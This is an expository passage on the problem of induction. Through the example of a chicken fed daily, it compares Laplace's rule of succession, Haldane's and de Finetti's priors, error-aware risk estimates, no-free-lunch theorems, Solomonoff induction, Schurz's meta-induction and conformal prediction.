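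Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, noticed this in 1847. If 100 cases have all been the same and 1,000 remain, the rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being the same, a result he called "at variance with all our notions". He explained that the rule uses only the count, so its probabilities are minimums that other knowledge can raise. But such knowledge can also lower them. Someone who knows that farmers kill chickens should be less confident than the rule suggests.

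Even someone with no other knowledge has to decide what to treat as equally likely. Laplace chose the values of θ. Treating all possible sequences of days with and without food as equally likely also looks neutral, but then the chicken's probability of being fed tomorrow is 50% after any record, and it never learns anything.

### A lump of probability on the law

Harold Jeffreys objected that Laplace's answer "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Scientists often think that a law has a good chance of being true without exception. In 1921 Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving such a law its own share of the prior probability, and in 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the consequences. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) reconstruct his calculation in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*.

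Half of the prior can be put on the law that the man always brings food, with the other half spread uniformly over θ. A run of 1,000 feedings is certain under the law but has a probability of 1/1,001 under the uniform half. Observing that run therefore multiplies the odds on the law by 1,001 and raises the law's probability from 1/2 to 1,001/1,002. This is the same fraction as before, but it is now the probability that the man will bring food forever. Even if the law is false, the probability that he brings no food tomorrow is only 1/1,002. The total probability of no food tomorrow is therefore (1/1,002)², or about one in a million, and the probability of another 1,000 feedings in a row is 99.95%.

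Wagenmakers and colleagues find the intuition behind this in the ancient physician Galen, who thought that a medicine that has always worked might be one that always will, but that a single patient's death would rule this out. Jeffreys's remedy describes scientists' confidence in laws much better than Laplace's rule does, but it also makes the chicken a thousand times more confident on its last morning. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, points out that the lump of prior probability is an assumption, since it does not come from the data.

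### De Finetti's theorem

Laplace and Haldane both took for granted that every day has the same θ. De Finetti showed in the 1930s that this follows from exchangeability. For an infinite sequence of successes and failures, his theorem states that order makes no difference to the probabilities if and only if there is a probability distribution μ over θ such that any particular series of n results with s successes has probability

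P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

So anyone who thinks order does not matter must assign the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown θ and has μ as a prior. A uniform μ gives Laplace's rule, and a μ with a lump of probability at θ = 1 gives Haldane's. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang, 2026) states the theorem for observations of any kind, with an unknown probability distribution in place of θ.

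Real sequences are finite, and some finite exchangeable sequences are not mixtures of this kind. But Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that the theorem holds approximately for a small part of a long sequence. If k yes-or-no observations come from an exchangeable sequence of n, some mixture matches all their probabilities to within 4k/n. For ten patient charts out of 10,000, the error is at most 0.4 percentage points.

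Exchangeability is a mathematical form of Hume's uniformity principle. Swapping tomorrow with any day in the record changes no probabilities, so we do not treat tomorrow differently merely because it has not happened yet. The theorem then explains how the past can guide forecasts, since all the days share one θ and whatever we learn about it from past days applies to future days. As the record grows, the forecast approaches the observed frequency, provided μ does not exclude the relevant values.

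De Finetti meant exchangeability as a description of what a person knows, not as a physical property of the sequence, according to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024). He also did not think that rationality required it. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) describes it as one of his "inductive assumptions". He also studied a weaker assumption, partial exchangeability, under which order makes no difference within a group of similar cases but the groups may differ. A hospital might treat its patients this way if it grouped those who came before a new virus arrived separately from those who came after. Even full exchangeability does not avoid the problem of grue, because nobody who expects to learn from emeralds can treat them as exchangeable under both "green or blue" and "grue or bleen".

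### Hypotheses that the record cannot separate

Now suppose the chicken considers only two hypotheses. On the pet hypothesis, the man will feed it every day, and on the slaughter hypothesis, he will feed it for 1,000 days and kill it on day 1,001. The chicken gives them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both predict each of the first 1,000 feedings with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of the slaughter hypothesis after all of them is

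(0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

The probability was 0.1 on the first morning and has not changed since. The danger on day 1,001 is therefore 10%, a hundred times what Laplace's rule gives for the same record. Laplace's prior is exchangeable, so a sequence with one missed feeding has the same probability whether the missed day is day 1,001 or any other. Before the first feeding, this prior gives 1,000 feedings followed by a day without food a probability of only about one in a million.

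In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) give the general result that if two hypotheses both entail the evidence, the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose one hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh but black everywhere else. No number of white swans in Raleigh helps to decide between them, though a single swan from another town would. Popper called this result "shattering" for the idea that probability theory explains induction, and argued that the evidence available in 1917 likewise could not favour either Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravitation. His conclusion seems too strong, because the result concerns only evidence on which the rival hypotheses agree.

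In some cases, an unbroken record even supports the hypothesis that the record is about to end. Suppose the chicken assigns its 0.9 probability to Laplace's uniform prior instead of the pet hypothesis. Under the uniform prior, 1,000 feedings in a row had a probability of 1/1,001, while under the slaughter hypothesis they were certain. After those feedings, the probability of slaughter the next day has risen from 10% to 99%.

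Assigning a 10% probability to slaughter on one particular day takes special knowledge, such as knowing that farmers in the area slaughter hens at a fixed age. A chicken without this knowledge might spread the 10% evenly over the first 2,000 days and put the rest on the pet hypothesis. Surviving 1,000 days would then rule out half the dates. The chance of slaughter on day 1,001 would be only about one in 19,000, but the chance of slaughter in the next 1,000 days would still be 5.3%.

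Martin and colleagues prefer a method that gives each hypothesis a degree of possibility instead of a prior probability. These degrees need not add up to one. The pet and slaughter hypotheses both entail the record, so both remain fully possible. Neither gets any positive support, because each has a rival that explains the record equally well. This accurately describes what the feedings show, but someone deciding whether to escape needs to know how likely slaughter is, and the method only places that probability between 0 and 1.

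### A constant chance of change

A chicken that has no particular date in mind may still think that its circumstances could change. A regime is a range of conditions within which the same relationships hold. Let c be the chance, each day, that the present regime ends and the feeding stops. If Laplace's rule applies within the regime, the probability of being fed tomorrow is

(1 − c) × (n + 1)/(n + 2).

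The second factor approaches 1 as the record grows, but the product can never exceed 1 − c. If c is one in a thousand, the chicken can never be more than 99.9% sure of being fed tomorrow. Even if feeding is certain while the regime lasts, the probability of another 1,000 feedings is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, the same as the probability of the first 1,000 was at the start.

The chicken could try to learn c from its record. With a uniform prior over c, 1,000 days without a change would give a probability of 1/1,002 that the regime ends tomorrow. But this calculation is the rule of succession again, and it assumes that the chance of a change stays the same from day to day. That assumption is false if farmers slaughter birds once they reach a certain weight.

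The following forecasts all start from the same 1,000 feedings:

| Assumption | Danger on day 1,001 | Chance of 1,000 more feedings |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior over θ | 0.1% | 50% |
| Half of the prior on an exceptionless law | 0.0001% | 99.95% |
| 0.9 on pet, 0.1 on slaughter on day 1,001 | 10% | 90% |
| Certain feeding until the regime ends, c = 0.1% | 0.1% | 37% |

### The chance that the argument is wrong

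Anyone who uses one of these forecasts also has to consider that its assumption may be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific reports on catastrophes. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, it is really giving the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

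P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. The same doubts would hardly affect a less extreme estimate, lowering 10% to 9.99%.

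The physicist Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that in a talk he mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster caused by black holes. When the calculated probability is that small, practically all the risk comes from the possibility that he and his colleagues made a mistake.

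To estimate that possibility, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

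Ord and colleagues also collect error rates. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database, but one study estimated that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues conclude from figures like these that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in a simple calculation is not unreasonable.

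These rates are imperfect measures of how often an argument is flawed. Retraction rates exclude flaws that nobody has noticed, and most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion. Applying any such rate to a new report also assumes that the report resembles those in the sample, which is another inductive inference. Still, a figure as low as one in a billion for the chance of a flaw in a long argument would be hard to defend.

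One safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running.

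When they corrected the flaw, however, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's reassuring conclusion held up. The probability of a disaster given a flawed argument can therefore be very low, and it affects the total risk as much as the chance of a flaw does. Error rates don't measure this probability. A natural estimate is the probability one would have given the disaster without the argument, but for an experiment that nobody has tried before, this may be little more than a guess.

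Ord and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider should not be the final assessment of its safety. If people would accept a risk equivalent to at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of a disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without harm, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

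A separate argument for the same conclusion can add reassurance. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments that rely on the same theory are not independent. Ord and colleagues also apply their formula to their own paper. Even someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong, and that the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, ends up with a probability of about one in ten million.

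### What Bayesian reasoning justifies

De Finetti's theorem shows that expectations come to match observed frequencies for anyone who accepts exchangeability. Wagenmakers and colleagues write that the theorem therefore gives a solution to Hume's problem. But Hume was asking why we should accept that the future is like the past, and anyone who accepts exchangeability has already accepted a precise version of that claim.

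Costa goes further and argues, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that the problem disappears once we see induction as keeping our beliefs coherent while the evidence changes, which requires no assumption that nature is uniform. He adds Cromwell's rule that we should never give an empirical hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change it. Laplace's prior breaks this sensible rule by giving the exceptionless law a probability of zero. But all the forecasts in the table are coherent, and their estimates of the danger on day 1,001 range from one in a million to one in ten. Costa also argues that coherent beliefs approach the truth in the long run under broad conditions, but the chicken does not live long enough for that to help.

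Popper and David Miller argued in the 1980s that probability theory does not describe induction at all. They split a hypothesis h into two parts, "h or x" and "h or not x", where x is the evidence. The evidence proves "h or x", so they took "h or not x" to be the part that goes beyond the evidence, and they showed that the evidence always lowers its probability. Suppose x says that the man feeds the chicken on the first day and h says that he feeds it on the second. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of "h or not x" falls from 5/6 to 2/3 after the first feeding. Popper and Miller called their result "completely devastating", though several philosophers disputed it. The probability of h itself rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is what a forecaster ordinarily means by learning from experience, even though a feeding on the first day does not entail one on the second.

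Colin Howson took a position between these extremes in *Hume's Problem* (2000). He compared Bayesian reasoning with deductive logic, which shows what follows from premises but does not supply them. A person's priors are the premises, conditionalisation is the rule of inference, and the new probabilities are the conclusion. To conditionalise is to adopt, after learning the evidence, the probabilities one previously held on the supposition that the evidence was true. On this view, an inductive inference can be sound even if nobody can justify the priors it starts from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a partial solution.

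Frank Ramsey had already objected that the new beliefs are justified only if the old ones were. In *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, De Canson (2025) uses the work of Charles Sanders Peirce to construct a reply on Howson's behalf. According to this reply, nobody starts an inquiry from nothing, so perhaps we need reasons only for changing our beliefs, not for holding the ones we already have. She then argues that the reply fails. Conditionalisation requires people to keep as much of their old outlook as the evidence allows, which makes sense only if the old outlook deserves some trust. If the chicken had chosen its 0.9 and 0.1 arbitrarily, it would have no good reason to feel bound by them on day 1,001.

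Howson could retreat to a weaker rule, that people should not hold a particular set of priors, learn the evidence and then fail to update accordingly. People could obey this rule by giving up the priors. De Canson notes that this version does not tell anyone what to believe, so it is not the logic of induction that Howson wanted. It can still help with forecasting. If one person puts the danger at 0.1% and another at 10% after the same 1,000 feedings, more feedings before day 1,001 would not have brought their estimates together. But they can see from their calculations that they disagree about whether this farmer slaughters his hens at that age, and they can ask him.

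## What learning theory can prove without assuming stability

A Bayesian has to choose a prior before she can learn anything from a record. A machine learning algorithm also needs something beyond the data, because many patterns fit any finite set of data. Whatever leads the algorithm to select one of these patterns over the others is its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems show that this bias cannot come from the data alone. Learning theorists have also proved some guarantees that hold in any world, but these ensure only that a learner will do nearly as well as its competitors.

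### Counting the rules that fit the data

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple no-free-lunch theorem by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner who sees the values at m of the inputs has to predict the value at another. A function that fits the data must match the m known values but can take any of the k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so there are kⁿ⁻ᵐ such functions. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them, whichever value we fix, so the functions that fit the data are split evenly among the k possible predictions.

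In one example, the inputs and the values are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. Sixteen inputs remain unseen, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion, send 0 to 0, and the same number send it to each of the other 18 values.

Most people would guess that f(x) = x. A rival formula, an arithmetical version of grue, is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this formula also fits the data perfectly, but it gives f(0) = 9 instead of 0.

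The rival and f(x) = x each belong to a family of 361 formulas. f(x) = x is one of 361 straight lines, and the rival is one of 361 formulas that add a straight line to x³ − 4x². A statistician might object that the rival comes from the family of 130,321 cubic formulas, which is flexible enough to fit any three observations, but she could equally place it in the smaller family. Choosing a small family protects a learner from being misled by coincidences, but it does not help her decide which small family to choose.

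### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when we try to learn from experience which families of functions to choose, for example by preferring straight lines because they worked well on earlier problems. Suppose there are N problems, and the solution to each is a complete function from n inputs to k values. There are kⁿ possible functions, and we can number them. A list of the N solutions is then itself a function, from each problem's place on the list to the number of its solution. After m problems are solved, k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ lists are still possible, and exactly k⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ⁿ of them put any given function next. Even if f(x) = x was the solution to the last ten problems, it comes next in no more of the remaining lists than any other function does.

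Evolution also depends on an initial bias to generalize to new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute one function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day, every creature receives the same input and survives only if it returns that number. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the population started with every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get a new input right on the fourth day. Real evolution did better, presumably because simple mechanisms form more easily than complicated ones, which biased the original population toward them.

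### Are all algorithms equally good?

David Wolpert, who proved the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that on average "all learning algorithms are equivalent". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, by Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, illustrates this with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories over three days, and any algorithm gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history.

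Cross-validation is a standard procedure that holds back part of the data and picks the method that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. On Wolpert's average, the two do equally well on new inputs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every possible history the same weight, like the chicken that treats all sequences of days as equally likely. They say this amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that his theorems depend on a uniform prior. He argues that if we average over all possible priors instead, as many favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already answered that treating all priors alike also needs a justification.

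This objection seems right, because a count of functions is not a probability. Someone can consistently think that f(x) = x is more probable than all the other 288 quintillion functions combined, but she cannot have got this opinion from the three observations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that does not use averages. Under this theorem, every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

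### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that most standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that somebody thinks worth considering. For example, empirical risk minimization picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. We can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the set.

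Suppose a hospital draws up 100 candidate rules for diagnosing sepsis and then tests them on n patients, and that these patients and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance that at least one of k rules has a sample error rate more than ε away from its true error rate is at most 2k·exp(−2nε²). With 1,700 patients, the hospital can be at least 95% confident that all 100 sample error rates are within five percentage points of the true rates. The rule with the fewest mistakes in the sample is then at most ten points worse than the best rule in the set. There is no such guarantee for the rule with the most mistakes. With a million rules instead of a hundred, the same guarantee would require only about 3,600 patients.

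The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it concerns the gap between a rule's error rate on the sample and its true error rate. If sepsis followed no pattern that the rules could capture, all 100 would do badly on the sample, and the hospital would see this.

Learning theory's guarantee doesn't justify the choice of rules, and the best rule in a bad set may be useless. It also doesn't justify the assumption that future patients will come from the same distribution as past ones. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. When a new virus starts to circulate, the guarantee still holds for the kind of patients the hospital used to have, but it may not hold for the patients it has now.

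Even this guarantee does not cover large neural networks. In experiments published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and standard networks learned the labels almost perfectly. The usual theorems give no useful guarantee for a set of rules flexible enough to fit random labels. Yet the same networks do well on new images when they are trained on real labels. A popular explanation is that, among all the functions that fit the data, training tends to find a simple one, and simple functions predict better.

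Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation owes its credibility to the older theory. The theorems support using small or inflexible *sets* of rules, even if every rule in the set is complicated. They know of no comparable theorem for simple individual rules, partly because a rule's simplicity depends on how we write it down. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but as a set they are infinitely flexible. If simple functions do predict better, that is a fact about the data we encounter, and it needs its own explanation.

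### Weighting programs by length

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a complete method of prediction. The method predicts a sequence of ones and zeros, such as a daily record of whether a chicken was fed. It uses every possible computer program for making such predictions. A program L bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts, and Bayes' theorem updates the weights after each observation.

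The error bound has a short proof. If a program has weight w and gives the whole observed sequence probability p, then the average gives that sequence a probability of at least wp, because the other programs can only add to it. A forecaster's total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the observed sequence, so the average's total loss exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w), which is L bits. This holds wherever the sequence comes from. If some 100-bit program predicts the sequence perfectly, the average's total loss is never more than 100 bits. Giving the true outcome a probability below 50% adds more than one bit to the loss, so this can happen fewer than 100 times, however long the sequence.

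Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) see universal induction as an answer to the no-free-lunch theorems in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The method assumes that the world has some structure a program can capture, but nobody has to specify that structure.

It would still have led the chicken to expect food on day 1,001. A program that always predicts food is short. One that predicts food for 1,000 days and none afterwards must also contain the number 1,000, which takes about ten more bits, so it starts with roughly a thousandth of the weight. As with the pet and slaughter hypotheses, the feedings leave that ratio unchanged. The surprise on day 1,001 adds about ten bits of loss, which is well within the bound.

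Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general procedure can identify them all. Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that no predictor that runs on a computer can learn every pattern a computer can produce. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is a zero if the predictor gives a one a probability above 50%, and a one otherwise. A program can generate this sequence, so another predictor could get every bit right, but the original predictor never gives the true bit more than a 50% chance.

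The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for "feed for 1,000 days, then stop", the slaughter program could be the shorter of the two. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language makes little difference to the average loss over a long enough sequence. But that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for any given sequence, two choices of language can give probabilities that differ by any ratio.

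### Information within reach

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that there is no absolute standard of simplicity, and propose accessibility as a replacement. Their version of Solomonoff's method gives each program access to everything the learner can look up, and favours programs that are short given that information. A few words are enough to specify the whole text of *Hamlet* to someone who has a copy, but no short instruction will retrieve next year's sports results, because they can't be looked up yet. A short instruction is also enough to use any programming language the learner already has, so the choice of a starting language matters much less.

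They prove that, up to a constant that depends on the underlying computer, another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner could not already reach. No short program can create such information. In the example with 19 numbers, a learner could easily write a program that picks f(x) = x after a single observation, but she could not single out the formula that sends 0 to 9 without already knowing the three observations.

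This explains well why nobody should blame a learner for failing to guess the contrived formula. But the authors acknowledge that they cannot be sure their method will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will be much better. They offer this version as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing power, so nobody can run it. They suggest that modern AI systems roughly approximate it, and cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions.

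Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's ideal is of much use as a guide. By Putnam's argument, any approximation that a computer can run loses the universal guarantee. Every working method also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under a suitable choice of language, so the advice to approximate it rules out none of them. He thinks researchers should instead find out what inductive bias each system has and where it fits. Ebtekar and colleagues tie the language to the learner's own information, which partly answers the objection about language but not the one about approximation. The chicken had access only to a record of feedings, and seeing the farmer's accounts would have helped it more than better mathematics.

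### Reichenbach's wager

Long before machine learning, Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if any method does. He considered a simple rule that takes the frequency observed so far as an estimate of the long-run frequency. If the frequency settles down to a limit, the estimates eventually get close to it and stay close, by the definition of a limit. If it never settles, there is no long-run frequency for any method to find, so the rule still does no worse than the alternatives.

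The argument doesn't single out Reichenbach's rule. A forecaster could predict zero for the first million days and follow the rule after that, and her estimates would converge just as surely. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) raises a different objection, that induction might not be the best method, because we cannot rule out in advance that a clairvoyant would predict individual events better than any extrapolation from frequencies.

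Convergence can still rule some methods out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies it to Goodman's emeralds, assuming that either all emeralds are green or they switch from green to blue at some date. A person who expects green until she sees a blue emerald will end up with the right theory in every case. A person who always expects the switch to come next will never reach the truth if all emeralds are green. This argument works whether the hypotheses are stated in terms of green or grue, but it depends on which sequences we consider possible, and for some other sets of possibilities it favours a grue hypothesis. It also doesn't provide a way to recognise when the learner has reached the truth. The chicken that expects food until none comes is following the recommended method, and it corrects its mistake on day 1,001, when the food fails to come.

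### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz repairs Reichenbach's argument by applying induction to methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist looks at the track records of all the predictors she can access and bases her own forecast on their forecasts. If one of them is a clairvoyant who keeps being right, she will soon follow the clairvoyant.

She should not just copy the predictor with the best record. Suppose there are two predictors, and each day the one she copies is wrong and the other is right. She is then always wrong, even though each predictor is right half the time. Schurz's method, which comes from research on online learning, instead takes a weighted average of the predictions. A predictor with total loss L so far gets a weight of exp(−ηL), where η controls how quickly the weight falls as losses add up.

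Regret is the amount by which the meta-inductivist's loss exceeds that of the best predictor. Suppose that there are k predictors and n rounds, that the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, and that averaging two forecasts never gives a worse loss than the average of their losses. The weights add up to k at the start. Another result of Hoeffding's implies that if her loss in a round is ℓ, the sum of the weights falls to at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. But the sum can never be smaller than the best predictor's own weight. If her total loss is L and the best predictor's is L*, it follows that

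exp(−ηL*) ≤ k·exp(−ηL + nη²/8), and therefore L − L* ≤ (ln k)/η + nη/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln k / n). Dividing by n then gives a regret per round of at most √(ln k / 2n). With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.034. She has to know n in advance to set η this way. Schurz gives a bound of 1.77·√(ln k / n) for a version that doesn't require this, or about 0.085 in the same case.

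These bounds hold for every possible sequence, including one an enemy designs to fool her. They guarantee that she will nearly match the best available predictor, but not that she will be right. If the best of the ten has an average loss of 0.6, hers may be as high as 0.634. If all ten are certain that the chicken will get food on day 1,001, she will be certain too, and her regret for that day will be zero even if no food comes.

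Schurz then uses meta-induction to justify induction about events. He argues that inductive methods have had better records than the alternatives so far, so meta-induction supports continuing to favour them. This avoids the circularity of the usual appeal to past success because meta-induction has an independent mathematical justification. But Sterkenburg objected in 2020 that the argument supports using an inductive method only for the next prediction, not as a general policy. In *Crossing levels metainduction and the problem of induction*, Henderson (2023) argues that it also depends on an approximation condition that does not hold. Schurz (2023) replies that her condition is too strong and maintains that a much weaker one is enough. In any case, the theorem supports using the weighted average, and the example of the two predictors shows that copying the leader can perform very badly.

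### Wolpert against meta-induction

In a 2023 paper in a philosophy journal, Wolpert mainly criticizes Schurz. He accepts the regret bounds but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The bounds compare two methods in the same world, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems compare each method's average performance over all worlds. He argues that conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method because it does well in a same-world comparison. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so the bounds have little relevance to real science.

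A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a meta-inductivist combines two predictors for 1,000 rounds. One always forecasts 1 and the other always forecasts 0, and the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome. Her regret is at most 0.019, so if every outcome is 1, her average loss is at most 0.019. One of the predictors must be right at least half the time, so her average loss can never exceed 0.519. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 has an average loss of exactly 0.5. Compared with that forecaster, the meta-inductivist's average loss is never more than 0.019 higher, and it is at least 0.481 lower if every outcome is 1.

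But her average loss over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences is also exactly 0.5. After any history, half of the sequences continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so a forecast of p has an average loss of ½(1 − p) + ½p, which is 0.5 for every p. She does much better than 0.5 on a few regular sequences and slightly worse on a huge number of irregular ones, and these differences cancel exactly.

In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz replies that nobody has to weight the sequences equally. He points out that, in the long run, equal weighting gives zero probability to all the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods, although there are infinitely many of them and only in them does intelligent prediction have a chance. Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he thinks that averaging over priors reintroduces the uniform prior. Wolpert had also shown that under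 some priors anti-cross-validation does better than chance and cross-validation does worse. Schurz answers that a meta-inductivist with access to the anti-cross-validator's forecasts would start to follow them.

Schurz has the stronger argument about the uniform prior. In the example, anyone who thinks there is at least a 4% chance that the outcomes will all be the same should expect to gain by using meta-induction. But that 4% is a prior probability, and it does not follow from the regret bound. For someone with no opinion about how regular the world is, the theorem shows only that the possible loss is small.

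### When the best predictor changes

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, apply Schurz's argument to distribution shift. They argue that nobody can show without circular reasoning that a trained model will meet conditions like those in its test data, so the most we can do is choose among methods by their records so far.

Such a record can be slow to reflect a change. Suppose a hospital combines the fever model, which gives feverish patients a 40% chance of sepsis, with a rival that gives them 10%. While the true rate is 40%, the fever model's expected Brier score per feverish patient is 0.24 and the rival's is 0.33. After the new virus arrives and the rate drops to 10%, the scores are 0.18 and 0.09. The rival now leads by 0.09 per patient, the same margin by which it used to trail, so if the hospital saw 1,000 feverish patients before the virus, it will have to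 see about 1,000 more before the two models have equal weights. The regret bound holds throughout, because it compares the combination with whichever single model is best over the entire period.

Staff who looked only at the last 30 feverish patients would notice the problem much sooner. Discounting old results would also make the weights adapt faster, but it would throw away useful evidence if conditions had not changed. The right rate of discounting depends on how often conditions change.

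## Uncertainty estimates and the conditions on their guarantees

A hospital that has found the best way to combine its models still doesn't know how far off the next forecast might be. One remedy is to give an interval with each forecast and guarantee how often such intervals will contain the outcome. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, does this for any model. The basic guarantee assumes only exchangeability, so if it fails when conditions change, we can trace the failure to that assumption.

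### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days each patient will stay. Staff take 99 patients whose records were not used to fit the model and measure the size of the model's error for each. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and, for 90% coverage, take the 90th. If that error is three days and the model predicts a stay of six days for the next patient, the interval runs from three to nine days. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule, which is to take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of n errors. Here α is the share of misses we accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

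The recipe works because of how the next patient's error, still unknown, could rank among all 100 errors. If the 100 patients are exchangeable, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th (largest). It lies inside the interval if it ranks between 1st and 90th, because then at most 89 of the other errors are smaller. The chance of that is 90 in 100. The argument also holds for a bad model, but its intervals will be wide.

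The step about ranks assumes exchangeability. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives an extreme example without it. If every calibration error is 0 and the new error is 1, the interval has zero width and zero coverage, however many calibration errors there are.

A shift can also make intervals too wide. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated outcomes that vary more when an input x is larger. The calibration inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most of the new inputs were near the lower end, where outcomes vary less. Coverage was 94.6% instead of 90%. Barber and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will make coverage too high or too low.

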